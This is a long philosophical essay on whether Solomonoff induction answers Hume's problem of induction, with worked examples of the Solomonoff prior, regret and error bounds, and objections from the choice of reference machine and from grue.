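# Does Solomonoff induction solve the problem of induction?

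## Hume's problem, Solomonoff's method, and who says that one solves the other

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964. The method treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the data, gives shorter programs more weight, and adjusts the weights as data come in. No real computer can fully carry it out, so people study it as an ideal. Some computer scientists, Marcus Hutter above all, have said that it solves the problem of induction, which is the problem of what reason we have to expect unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. Philosophers have argued about this since the eighteenth century, and many think the problem has no solution.

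### Hume's dilemma and the problem of the priors

David Hume set out the problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and again, more briefly, in 1748. Bread has nourished people so far, so they expect the next loaf to nourish them too. In *The Problem of Induction*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Henderson reconstructs Hume's argument as a dilemma. The step from past loaves to the next one presupposes that unobserved instances resemble observed ones. A demonstration, the kind of reasoning found in mathematics, cannot establish that principle, because it only reaches conclusions that nobody can deny without contradiction, and we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature changes tomorrow. The support would then have to come from experience, by arguing that nature will stay uniform because it has been uniform so far. But that argument also infers the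 future from the past, so it assumes the principle it is meant to support. Hume thought that habit, rather than reason, produces the expectation that bread will nourish, and he did not tell anyone to give it up.

In 1955 Nelson Goodman added a difficulty with the invented word "grue", which applies to things examined before some future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so we cannot decide which pattern to expect to continue just by assuming that nature is uniform.

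Henderson describes one escape route that matters for Solomonoff. Hume's argument excludes a purely a priori proof that the next loaf will nourish. It does not obviously exclude an a priori proof that the next loaf will *probably* nourish. Anyone who hopes to answer Hume with the mathematics of probability is on this route, and the usual vehicle is Bayes's rule:

P(hypothesis | data) = P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(data)

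A reasoner starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called its prior. When data arrive, she multiplies each prior by the probability of those data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The problem of the priors is that this rule doesn't determine which priors she should start with. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, calls the axioms of probability "mute about how to choose the prior".

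A prior that seems perfectly neutral can make it impossible to learn from data. If every sequence of n bits has the same prior probability, then after a million 1s in a row the chance of another 1 is still exactly one half, and no amount of data will change it. Pierre-Simon Laplace used a prior that allows learning, treating every possible frequency of sunrise between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Taking the sun to have risen on 1,826,213 days, he put the chance of its failing to rise tomorrow at 1 in 1,826,215. But a prior that is uniform over frequencies is not uniform over their square roots, so treating all cases alike depends on how one describes the cases. Laplace's prior also gives probability zero to any strict law such as "all ravens are black". Since zero multiplied by anything is zero, no number of black ravens could confirm the law, as Hutter points out.

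Hume's question then becomes what reason we have to adopt a prior that lets us learn from the past. The "Bayesian establishment view", as Sterkenburg (2026) calls it in *Solomonoff Induction*, is that there is no absolute reason. On this view, data support a prediction only relative to a prior, the prior expresses an assumption about the world, and any such assumption will suit some circumstances and fail in others. Solomonoff proposed a single prior to use in all circumstances.

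### How to build the Solomonoff prior

Solomonoff's method represents the data as a string of bits. A hypothesis is a program that reads the bits so far and outputs a probability for the next one. A program that always outputs one half represents a fair coin, and a program that only outputs probabilities of 0 or 1 predicts every bit with certainty. Laplace's rule can be written as a one-line program, and the hypotheses also include any scientific theory whose predictions someone could in principle program.

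To compare programs by length, one has to fix a language. Solomonoff's theory does this with a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program that any other computer can run. Call it the reference machine. The length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given object on this machine is the object's Kolmogorov complexity. A million 0s have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A million coin flips almost always have a complexity of about a million bits, because nothing much shorter than a copy of the flips will reproduce them. (Another reference machine would give other lengths. The difference between two machines never exceeds a constant, but the constant can be large.)

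Each program of L bits now gets the weight 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a dialogue in which Ashley, a sceptical computer scientist, raises a problem with this weighting to Blaine, an enthusiast. If every string of bits counts as a program, Ashley objects, then "0" and "1" get a half each, which uses up all the probability, and "01" adds another quarter. The weights of the strings of each length add up to 1, so the total over all lengths is infinite.

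The standard remedy is a prefix-free code, in which no valid program is the beginning of another. Half of all infinite strings of coin flips begin with 0, a quarter begin with 10, and in general a fraction 2⁻ᴸ begin with a given program of L bits. In a prefix-free code, no infinite string can begin with two different programs, so these fractions never overlap and their sum cannot exceed 1, a limit known as Kraft's inequality. For instance, the four programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which sum to exactly 1.

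The Solomonoff prior of a sequence x is a sum over all programs:

M(x) = the sum, over every program p, of 2⁻ᴸ⁽ᵖ⁾ × p(x)

Here L(p) is the length of the program and p(x) is the probability it gives to the whole of x, which one gets by multiplying together its probabilities for each bit in turn. Prediction is a ratio of two such sums. Write x1 for the sequence x with a 1 added at the end:

P(next bit is 1 | x) = M(x1) / M(x)

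The division takes care of Bayes's rule, since a program that gave x a low probability contributes little to either sum. (Some programs run forever without an answer, so the chances of a 0 and a 1 can add up to less than 1. The version on Arbital divides by M(x0) + M(x1) instead, which repairs this.)

Hutter gives a description that is equivalent up to a constant factor and that some people find easier. If the reference machine is given endless fair coin flips as its program, M(x) is the probability that its output begins with x. The programs now print bits directly, and a sequence has more weight when the programs that print it are shorter or more numerous. They can still represent random processes such as a fair coin, which corresponds to the program that copies the rest of its input to its output. Each further bit of data then requires one more bit of program, which halves the weight,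 just as a probability of one half would.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, present the result as combining two old maxims. Epicurus, around 300 BC, advised people to keep every theory consistent with the observations. Occam's razor, as they state it, discards all but the simplest. Solomonoff's sum includes every program that the data have not ruled out, which satisfies Epicurus, and favours the short ones, which largely satisfies Occam. Keeping the other programs matters for prediction, as an example from Vitányi and Li's *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* (January 1999) illustrates. They imagine a coin whose chance of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3, with odds of two to one on 1/3. The likelier hypothesis alone gives heads a chance of 1/3, but the right forecast is the weighted average over both hypotheses,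 4/9.

It is doubtful that any of this *justifies* Occam's razor. Blaine offers a proof that very complex hypotheses must, in the limit, be less probable than simple ones. Ashley points out that the result doesn't depend on program length, because anyone who spreads a finite amount of probability over an infinite list of hypotheses must eventually give ever smaller amounts, however they measure complexity. Sterkenburg argues that the method predicts well because the sum reserves a fixed share of weight for every hypothesis in the class, and he cannot see what the preference for simplicity adds to that explanation.

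### A worked example

In an example with only two hypotheses, "fair coin" might be a program of 6 bits and "alternate 0 and 1, starting with 0" a program of 10. These lengths are invented; the real ones would depend on the reference machine. The coin starts with a weight of 2⁻⁶ and alternation with 2⁻¹⁰, so the coin has an advantage of 16 to 1. If the data are 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, each bit halves the coin's weight, because the coin hypothesis gave that bit a probability of one half, and leaves the weight of alternation unchanged.

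| Bits seen | Weight of "fair coin" | Weight of "alternate" | Odds | Chance that the next bit fits the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2⁻⁶ | 2⁻¹⁰ | 16 to 1 for the coin | 52.9% |
| 4 | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰ | level | 75% |
| 10 | 2⁻¹⁶ | 2⁻¹⁰ | 64 to 1 for alternation | 99.2% |

The combined weight is 2⁻¹⁰ + 2⁻¹⁶ after ten bits, and 2⁻¹⁰ + 2⁻¹⁷ if an eleventh bit continues the pattern. Dividing the second by the first gives the last figure, 129/130.

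A third program, a relative of "grue", alternates for ten bits and then prints only 1s. If the instruction to switch takes 8 more bits, the program's length is 18 bits. It predicts all ten observed bits correctly, as plain alternation does, but predicts a different eleventh bit. Adding it lowers the forecast only from 99.2% to 98.9%, because it began with 1/256 of plain alternation's weight. Since the ten observations fit both programs equally well, the preference for continued alternation comes entirely from the prior, and someone who shares Hume's doubt will want to know what justifies that prior.

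### Who claimed what

Solomonoff himself made fairly restrained claims. His 1964 paper, *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference*, proposed several models for prediction. Sterkenburg notes that Solomonoff already saw that one of them, a mixture of all computable probability distributions, was not itself computable. In 1997 Solomonoff wrote that his algorithmic probability could nevertheless serve as "a kind of 'Gold Standard' for induction systems", meaning a standard against which to measure practical methods.

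Vitányi and Li went further, writing that Solomonoff had "successfully invented a 'perfect' theory of induction". They contrasted this with the view, which they attributed to Hume, that true induction is impossible because a conclusion can only unpack what the known data and methods already contain. This is an unusual reading of Hume, and it omits the circularity at the centre of the usual reconstruction of his argument. They were more careful in the 2019 edition of their textbook, where, as Sterkenburg quotes them, the approach "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution".

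Hutter has made the claim most often. In 2000 he introduced AIXI, an idealised agent that acts on Solomonoff's predictions, and wrote in the abstract that Solomonoff's theory "formally solves the problem of sequence prediction for unknown prior distribution" (reprinted in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, 2025). In 2007 he wrote that Solomonoff "completed the Bayesian framework". According to the abstract of his talk in Caltech's *Machine Learning & Scientific Computing Series*, the theory "essentially constitutes a conceptual solution to the induction problem". He was more cautious in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), where he listed grue among the open issues, judged the arguments "likely not yet sufficient to convince the (scientific) world", and allowed that further discussion might reveal a catch in the theory.

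Two years later Rathmanner and Hutter concluded that Solomonoff induction "solves the problem of inductive inference". They restate Hume's circularity argument accurately and accept that, because of it, "induction cannot be proven". Their comparison with classical logic is the best clue to what they meant by "solves". They write that Solomonoff solved the problem of how to reason inductively in the same or a similar sense as classical logic solves the problem of how to reason deductively. Their table of correspondences pairs Bayes's rule with modus ponens (from "A" and "if A then B", infer "B") and the prior with the non-logical axioms. Classical logic solves its problem without a proof that anyone's axioms are true. By the same standard, a solution to induction would be a full and exact statement of how to do it, which is not what Hume asked for.

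Researchers still make this claim. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks at Google DeepMind to imitate Solomonoff's predictor, and remarked in a footnote that Solomonoff's method "arguably solved the century-old induction problem". *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) continued the work on such approximations.

Many people outside computer science know the idea from Yudkowsky's dialogue, *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*, which appeared on Arbital in December 2015 and reached a larger audience on the forum LessWrong in March 2021 (Yudkowsky 2021). Blaine, one of the speakers, boasts that the method "eats superintelligences like potato chips". He compares Solomonoff to Claude Shannon, who explained in 1950 how a machine with unlimited computing power could play perfect chess. Shannon's explanation cleared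 up a confusion about what playing chess involves, long before any machine could beat a champion. The LessWrong commenter gjm replied that Shannon's method needed only a finite amount of computation, and that a crude version could have run on hardware of the day. Gjm found some of Yudkowsky's more dramatic claims "overblown", but accepted the preference for short programs as a promising heuristic.

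On Hume, however, the dialogue claims less than its reputation suggests. In its main argument, you give a probability of at least 2^−1,000,000 to the idea that simple mechanisms can predict your universe well. Each bit by which that idea out-predicts its rivals doubles its odds against them, so about a million such bits offset the low starting probability. To go on rejecting induction, you would have to start from an even smaller probability. Ashley grants that this is "a more forceful pragmatic answer" than the last one she heard, but adds that there was perhaps never a shortage of good pragmatic answers. Earlier she allows that a related argument may expose absurd priors "even if that doesn't resolve Hume's problem of induction". Blaine doesn't dispute this. He concedes that "Logic can't dictate prior probabilities absolutely", and that Solomonoff induction may lead to good epistemology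 without being all of it. He argues that someone who insists on the tiny probability is being unreasonable, which is probably true but isn't a proof.

Bolder wording appeared on LessWrong, where at least one tutorial offered Solomonoff's method to philosophers as the answer to how anyone could justify induction. It would be a mistake to attribute that claim to Ashley and Blaine.

"Solves the problem of induction" can therefore carry at least three meanings, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another.

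1. *Solomonoff induction states a complete rule for inductive inference.* The comparison with logic supports this reading, and so does the talk of a gold standard. The claim is in trouble if the rule leaves something important open, such as the choice of reference machine.
2. *Solomonoff induction is sure to predict well under stated conditions.* This is a matter for theorems, which limit the method's total error when a computable process generates the data, and for whether the conditions hold in the world.
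3. *Solomonoff induction gives a non-circular reason to trust induction.* Only this would answer Hume. An advocate would have to defend the prior without pointing to how well simple hypotheses have done so far.

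## What the convergence theorems prove, and whether they answer Hume

Most of the theorems in favour of Solomonoff induction rest on the fact that a weighted sum is never smaller than the share any one hypothesis contributes to it. So the method can never do much worse than any of its hypotheses.

### Dominance and the regret bound

The usual score for comparing predictors here is logarithmic loss. A predictor that gave probability q to the bit that occurred loses −log₂ q bits. It loses 1 bit if it gave that bit 50%, about 0.01 bits if it gave it 99%, and about 6.6 bits if it gave it 1%. The probability a predictor gives a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities it gives each successive bit, and logarithms turn products into sums. So its total loss on a sequence x is −log₂ of the probability it gave to x.

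Now take any hypothesis p in Solomonoff's sum and call its weight w. M(x) contains the term w × p(x), and no other term is negative, so

M(x) ≥ w × p(x)

This is dominance. Taking −log₂ of both sides gives

total loss of M ≤ total loss of p + log₂(1/w)

The regret against p therefore never exceeds −log₂ w bits. For a program of L bits, w is 2⁻ᴸ, so the limit is L bits. Sterkenburg (2026) proves the −log₂ w bound for Bayesian mixtures in general. The proof assumes nothing about where the data come from, so the bound would hold even if a malicious opponent chose every bit.

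In the earlier example with "fair coin" and "alternate", "alternate" has 1/17 of the starting weight. The mixture can therefore lose at most log₂ 17, or 4.09 bits, more than "alternate" does. On alternating data, it loses 4.07 bits over the first ten predictions and 0.02 over all later predictions.

In the Arbital dialogue, Blaine applies the same reasoning to a baby. If an infant's innate wiring amounts to a 75-megabyte program, he argues, then Solomonoff induction can fall behind the baby by at most 75 megabytes of error in total, however many observations they both predict. Each time it gives the next pixel half the probability that the baby gives, it permanently uses up one bit of that allowance.

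### A rule with a 200-bit head start

Blaine also uses the bound to show how hard it is to stay deluded. In one example, the reference machine has a very short program for a fixed rule, "the next bit is 1 with probability 99%", while Laplace's rule takes 200 bits more. The fixed rule therefore starts with odds of 2²⁰⁰ to 1 in its favour, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ to 1.

Suppose the data are half 1s and half 0s, so that Laplace's rule soon settles near 50%. Each 1 improves the stubborn rule's odds by a factor of 0.99/0.5, which is a gain of 0.99 bits. Each 0 divides them by 0.5/0.01, or 50, which is a loss of 5.64 bits. The rule thus loses about 4.66 bits per pair, and 200 bits last for 43 pairs. Laplace's rule also loses about 3 bits while it learns the frequency, which delays the crossover slightly, to 88 observations if the bits alternate. (Blaine rounds to 4 bits a pair and gets 100 observations,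 less than two seconds of data at 60 bits a second.)

Ashley sees that she chose the wrong kind of prejudice. To keep the delusion going, she needs a machine that gives a tiny weight to *every* hypothesis that would do better, however much weight it gives the stubborn rule. If the fair coin and the other better hypotheses each take two billion bits, the stubborn rule keeps its lead for about 860 million observations, or five and a half months. The delay is finite for any given machine, but there is no longest delay, because someone can always propose a worse machine.

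### Solomonoff's error bound

The regret bound compares one predictor with another. Comparing predictions with the truth requires an assumption about the source of the data. Solomonoff assumed that the source is computable, meaning that some program can calculate the probability of each next bit.

If a program of L bits generates the sequence without randomness, that program predicts it with no loss, so the total loss of Solomonoff's method is at most L bits. Each time the method gives the correct bit a probability below 1/2, it adds more than one bit to the loss. For a sequence generated by a 1,000-bit program, this can therefore happen fewer than 1,000 times, even over infinitely many predictions.

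For random sources the comparison is with the true probabilities. Rathmanner and Hutter state the theorem that Solomonoff published in 1978. Let μ be the source and K(μ) the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. Then

the sum, over all predictions, of the expected value of (M's probability − μ's probability)² ≤ K(μ) × ln 2 + a constant

The proof averages the regret against μ over the sequences that μ might produce. At each step the average extra loss is at least as large as the average squared gap between the two forecasts, so a limit on the total extra loss also limits the total of the squared gaps. An infinite sum of squares can only be finite if the squares shrink towards zero, so M's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

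This is a strong theorem. Statisticians often assume that observations are independent, or that frequencies stay constant over time, and Solomonoff needed neither assumption. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of every 74th binary digit of π, a pattern that people would find very hard to spot and that the method must eventually predict. The theorem also removes a defect of Laplace's prior, which gave "all ravens are black" no chance at all. On the Solomonoff prior the law starts with some positive probability. If the source is computable and never produces a non-black raven, the probability that all future ravens are black tends to 1. (Whether the method raises that probability by the right amount with each raven is a question they leave open.)

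### What Hume could still ask

Followers of Karl Popper, who denied that science uses induction, rightly complain that Li and Vitányi's textbook misstates Hume's problem, but this mistake doesn't weaken the theorems.

A stronger objection targets the assumption that the source is computable. Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter calls this an inductive assumption like any other, and one that is hard to evaluate. Anyone who thinks it holds universally has to believe something like a physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that nature never does anything a computer could not calculate. Past experience can't establish that this will hold in the future without the circularity Hume described.

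The assumption that the world is computable is also too weak, by itself, to justify expecting bread to nourish us tomorrow. A world in which bread nourishes people until midnight tonight and poisons them afterwards is computable too.

The convergence theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular prediction will be accurate, because a finite total of errors can fall anywhere in the sequence. Rathmanner and Hutter write that the bounds on the total "say nothing about the nth prediction itself". Someone who has seen a billion bits doesn't know whether the source takes a hundred bits to describe or a trillion, so she can't tell how much error is still to come. Blaine reckons that after one second of video, Solomonoff induction would already predict the vast majority of pixels at least as well as the baby. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from a limit on the total error.

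The results about single predictions are rather strange. After n 1s in a row, the probability that M gives to a 0 is 2⁻ᴷ⁽ⁿ⁾, up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the number n. Round numbers have short descriptions, so M gives a 0 more probability after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, though both probabilities are tiny. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this as sensible caution, since simple numbers often turn up in nature and technology. They add that someone who had lost count of the observations would average over the possible values of n, which would smooth out the peaks. This matters for Hume's problem because the forecast comes from the prior. The probability of a 0 falls as it does because "all 1s" and "1s until the millionth" started with particular weights.

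Rathmanner and Hutter come closest to Hume with a bound on future errors. After n observations x, the expected total of errors still to come (measured by a slightly different distance between forecasts) is at most

(K(μ | x) + K(n)) × ln 2 + a constant

where K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest program for the source when the program can read the past data for free. They imagine a sequence that repeats a single image whose complexity is a million bits. Before the first showing, the bound on total error is in the hundreds of thousands. After one showing it is very small, because the program now only has to say "copy that again".

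But the bound is small only when the past data are a good guide to the source. If the sequence is about to switch to something new and complicated, K(μ | x) is almost as large as K(μ), so the observations have barely lowered the bound. Rathmanner and Hutter accept that nobody can know in advance how closely later data will match earlier data. They write that their bound does not assume the uniformity of nature "but rather accounts for it", which is a fair description. The theorem shows that if the future resembles the past, a reasoner who uses this method will make few further mistakes. Hume could have accepted that without changing his position, because he was asking what reason we have to believe that the future will resemble the past.

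### Doing well whenever any method can

A defender of Solomonoff can reply better by dropping the claim about nature and returning to the regret bound. Sterkenburg cites the statistician Mark Schervish, who quipped in 1985 that, as far as he knew, nature was not subject to the same computability limits as statisticians. The world may not be computable, but any method a person can follow presumably is, and the regret bound covers all such methods. Whatever the world does, Solomonoff's predictor loses at most L bits more than any computable rival of length L, so if any such rival succeeds, Solomonoff's predictor does too, to within a constant.

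Rathmanner and Hutter give a version of this for incomputable sources. A coin's chance of heads might be a number that no program can calculate. The predictions of Laplace's rule would still converge to that number, and because the rule is a short program, M's predictions would converge to it too.

Sterkenburg notes the resemblance to Hans Reichenbach's "vindication" of induction from the 1930s. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can show that induction will work, but argued that it works if any method does. His rule was to take the frequency observed so far as the estimate of the long-run frequency. If the long-run frequency exists, the estimates must converge to it, and if it doesn't exist, no rule can find it. But infinitely many other rules converge to the same limit, including rules that give silly answers for the first billion observations. The regret bound improves on this because it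 applies from the first observation and quantifies the possible shortfall.

Gerhard Schurz takes a related approach in *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019). His "meta-inductivist" watches the prediction methods available to her and gives more weight to those that have done well. Theorems about learning from expert advice guarantee that in the long run she does about as well as the best of them, in any possible world. Schurz then adds the empirical premise that ordinary induction has the best record so far, and concludes that the meta-inductivist should now rely on it. He argues that this is no longer circular because the case for following track records did not depend on induction. Solomonoff's version uses every computable method instead of a limited set of available ones.

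I think this reply goes further toward answering Hume than any theorem about convergence to the truth, because it is a priori and assumes nothing about the course of nature. But it only compares Solomonoff's predictor with other methods. On a sequence that no computable method can predict, Solomonoff's predictor will fail too. Someone harmed by relying on it could say only that no method of comparable simplicity would have prevented the harm.

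The guarantee also doesn't determine a single forecast for the next observation. Schwarz, in *The subjective Bayesian answer to the problem of induction*, describes someone who starts out confident that she will see 100 black ravens followed by a white one. After 100 black ravens she expects a white one, and she has broken no law of probability. A predictor can give 99% of its starting weight to her hypothesis and the remaining 1% to the ordinary Solomonoff prior, M. It then gives every sequence at least 1/100 of the probability that M gives it, so its cumulative log loss never exceeds M's by more than log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, and its regret bound against every computable method is only that much looser. But after 100 black ravens, it still predicts that raven 101 will be white. If two predictors with almost the same guarantee disagree about the next raven, the guarantee can't be our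 reason for expecting a black one.

The reply also has an internal difficulty, because no computable method can match every computable method in this way, as Hilary Putnam argued. The predictor with the guarantee is therefore not computable, so a person could not follow it.

### Whether the theorems favour simplicity

If the bounds don't give a reason to choose one predictor over another, simplicity might. Blaine argues that complex hypotheses must in the limit be less probable, which looks like a proof of Occam's razor from pure logic. At most 99 hypotheses can each have a probability above 1%, since 100 of them would add up to more than 100%. Every hypothesis more complex than the most complex of these therefore has a probability of at most 1%. The same reasoning works for any other threshold, and it requires only that each level of complexity contains finitely many hypotheses.

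The argument is valid, but Ashley's objection that it never uses program length seems decisive. Any ranking with finitely many hypotheses at each level would work as well, such as ranking them by the number of letters needed to state each one in Finnish. The argument also gives no reason to prefer one particular hypothesis to another, such as "green" to "grue". One could assign 99% to a program a billion bits long and divide the rest among the others, and the probabilities would still dwindle towards the end of the list. Blaine's reply, that a theory deserves credit for inspiring a simple argument even when the argument turns out not to need the theory, seems too generous.

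Rathmanner and Hutter give a more interesting argument for Occam's razor. They treat all programs of some large length ℓ as equally likely. If a program needs only L bits, the other ℓ − L bits are padding and can be anything, so 2^(ℓ−L) of the long programs are in effect copies of it. Their combined share is 2⁻ᴸ, which is Solomonoff's weight. Indifference between programs therefore leads to a preference for short ones, and they call this a "fundamental justification for Occam's razor".

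Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) sets out the argument that many writers on the subject seem to have in mind: Solomonoff's predictors prefer simplicity and are reliable, so predictors that prefer simplicity are reliable. His objection uses a theorem that Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Hutter published in 2013. A source is "effective" if an algorithm can approximate its probabilities ever more closely from below. The theorem shows that the Solomonoff predictors, over all possible reference machines, are exactly the Bayesian mixtures that spread weight over all effective sources, with *any* effective choice of weights. So even an effective weighting that looks perverse to us is a preference for short programs on some other machine.

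The error bound doesn't depend on short programs either. Sterkenburg points out that the same proof limits the total expected error of any Bayesian mixture to −log₂ w, where w is the weight the mixture gives the true source, provided that source is among its hypotheses. A predictor is reliable because it gave the truth some weight. The argument for Occam's razor therefore amounts to the claim that a predictor which assumes an effective source will do well if the source is effective. His 2026 chapter extends the point to the argument from indifference. Feeding the machine flips of a heavily biased coin instead of a fair one yields the same class of predictors, even though a program's length no longer determines its weight.

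Program length does affect the size of the bound. The larger a hypothesis's weight, the smaller the bound on prediction error if that hypothesis is true. The weights can't add up to more than 1, so they can't all be large. Favouring short programs means assuming that short programs describe the world well. That assumption has seemed sound so far, but Hume asked whether past success gives us any reason to expect future success.

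### Justification from where one already stands

Some philosophers respond by accepting a weaker standard of justification. Colin Howson argued in *Hume's Problem* (2000) that inductive reasoning, like deduction, can be sound relative to its premises. The premises are the prior probabilities, and the rule of inference is Bayesian updating. Howson wrote that "you must put synthetic judgments in to get synthetic judgments out", where a synthetic judgment is a claim about the world rather than one that is true by definition. On this view the Solomonoff prior is a very broad premise, which is consistent with Rathmanner and Hutter's comparison of the prior to the non-logical axioms of a deductive theory.

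De Canson (2025), in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*, reconstructs Howson's view in its most attractive form. On this view, people always start with a whole system of beliefs, and they need to justify only how they change it when evidence arrives. She then argues that the view fails on its own terms, because it requires justifying the updating rule independently of any justification of the priors.

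Part of her case depends on two ways of reading the rule. It might mean "you ought to see to it that, if you hold this prior, you move to that posterior", which a person can obey by giving up the prior. Or it might mean "if you hold this prior, you ought to move to that posterior". Howson needs this stronger version, because only the stronger version tells people what to infer from the priors they actually have. But it seems odd that a ridiculous prior should create a duty to believe ridiculous things.

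Schwarz objects more bluntly that the subjective Bayesian answer amounts to giving up. He thinks that someone who looks at all the evidence and concludes that the sun will explode before tomorrow is irrational, and that a solution should explain why. In a comment under his post, he allowed that Solomonoff induction might be a candidate for such a solution, but he was not fully convinced. He said he had never seen a careful presentation that did not assume that the world can be modelled as a string of projectible properties, which are properties whose past pattern one may extend to new cases.

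Yudkowsky accepts that justifying induction is circular and tries to show that the circularity is harmless. In "Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom" (2008), he asks why he should trust Occam's razor or induction, and admits that he can only answer by using them. One premise of Hume's argument, as Henderson lists them, is that an argument for a principle may not presuppose that principle. Yudkowsky in effect rejects this premise for a person's most basic ways of reasoning. He still questions them, but he has to use the mind he has. He distinguishes this from ordinary circular argument, in which someone assumes a conclusion and stops looking. A person who reflects in his way might find faults in her own methods and correct them.

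This is a reasonable account of how people improve their thinking, but it won't persuade someone who starts from different assumptions. Yudkowsky himself imagines creatures who believe that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. When asked why they keep using a method that has always failed, they cite its past failures as evidence that it will work next time.

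## Results against the claim: the choice of machine and uncomputability

Yudkowsky's creatures could adopt Solomonoff induction and still, for a very long time, expect the opposite of whatever has happened before. They would only need to choose a reference machine on which their favourite rules have short programs. Defenders of the method usually reply, citing a theorem, that the choice of machine makes little difference.

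### The invariance theorem

A universal machine can run an interpreter, which is a program that lets it execute programs written for another machine. Let U and V be two universal machines, and suppose that an interpreter for V takes c bits on U. Any program for V then also runs on U once someone puts the interpreter in front of it, so

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

for every x, where K_U(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x measured on U. The same holds in the other direction with another interpreter. However long x is, the two complexities never differ by more than the length of the longer interpreter. This is the invariance theorem. A similar result holds for the two Solomonoff priors: each gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it.

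The constant c doesn't depend on x, but it can be arbitrarily large. Müller gives an example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. If s is the result of a million fair coin tosses, an ordinary machine gives it a probability of about 2^−1,000,000, because no short program prints it. A second machine prints s when its program is the single bit 0. When the program begins with 1, it skips that bit and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The second machine is therefore universal, and it gives s a probability above 1/2. It can imitate the ordinary machine by adding one bit to each program, but the ordinary machine needs an interpreter of about a million bits to imitate the second, because the interpreter has to contain s.

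Sterkenburg points out that the order of choices matters. If someone fixes two machines and then lets the sequence grow, the difference per bit of data approaches zero. But if the sequence comes first, the difference between two machines chosen afterwards "can be literally anything". Anyone making a prediction is in the second situation, because they have a particular, finite record of data.

### Swapped lengths and grue

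Suppose that on one machine the program for "all zeros" is 10 bits long and the program for "ten zeros, then ones" is 30 (invented lengths again). Both programs output ten zeros first, so seeing ten zeros leaves the odds where they started, at 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, in favour of "all zeros". If we ignore all other programs, the chance of another 0 is 99.9999%. On a machine with the two lengths swapped, Solomonoff's formula, applied just as correctly to the same ten zeros, gives odds of about a million to one in favour of "ten zeros, then ones", and the chance of another 0 is about one in a million.

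An eleventh 0 would refute "ten zeros, then ones". But the second machine might also have short programs that switch after eleven zeros, or twelve. By the regret bound, the predictor can wrongly expect a switch fewer than 30 times if "all zeros" takes 30 bits, but almost a billion times if it takes a billion bits.

In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) uses a sequence of this kind to argue that Solomonoff's method doesn't solve Goodman's problem about grue. In Python, a loop that prints 0 for ever is shorter than one that counts to ten and then switches, but this depends on which instructions are basic in Python. Goodman made the same point about words. Let "bleen" apply to things examined before the date if they are blue, and to all other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to mention the date to define "green".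 So Solomonoff's formula favours green over grue only if someone has already picked a machine that does.

### Whether more data remove the difference

The most common reply is that the predictors agree in the end. Each Solomonoff prior gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability any other gives it, so they all agree on which events have probability zero. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two reasoners who agree in this way and see the same data will come to agree about all future data, with probability 1 according to the reasoners themselves.

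Sterkenburg notes that for any two Solomonoff predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. A defender can probably accept these exceptions, since they have probability zero on either prior. The short run is harder to dismiss, because the theorem does not establish when the predictions will agree, and people have to predict the next emerald after seeing a finite number of them.

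Rathmanner and Hutter accept that, for any continuation of a short record, there is a machine that predicts it. They propose lengthening the record by putting background knowledge before the data, in the extreme case all of science. The record is then so long that the choice of machine should hardly affect the prediction.

This seems right for the languages programmers use, since an interpreter for one of them is tiny compared with the scientific record. It doesn't help against a machine designed with that record in mind. Müller's construction also works if s is the entire scientific record followed by a morning on which the sun fails to rise. On that machine, a one-bit program fits all the evidence so far and predicts no sunrise tomorrow. However much data we have, there is a machine for which it isn't enough to correct the prediction.

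### Contrived machines and natural ones

Most people would call such a machine a cheat. Blaine makes this argument in the Arbital dialogue, using the example of a crackpot who expects Canada to invade the United States. To get that prediction out of Solomonoff induction, the crackpot would have to propose an enormously complicated machine, and everyone else would see what he was doing. Blaine thinks good epistemology can't stop people from undermining themselves, but it can make it more obvious when they are about to.

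He adds that data will outweigh even a quite outrageous choice of machine, including the earlier one that takes two billion bits to express a fair coin. Its owner can't switch to a worse machine when the evidence contradicts her predictions, because that would be changing her prior. Ashley asks about a machine that needs a googol (10¹⁰⁰) bits. At 60 bits a second, someone observing for the age of the universe would receive fewer than 10²⁰ bits, so in practice the data would never outweigh that choice of machine. Blaine can only answer that its owner's folly would be very visible.

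It is also unclear by what standard the machine is contrived. Ashley observes that the crackpot can present a second machine on which his first one has a short code, and even a machine that has a short code for itself. Blaine suggests counting the wheels and gears needed to build the machine in our universe. This is sensible, but it relies on what people have learned about physics from experience, so it can't justify learning from experience.

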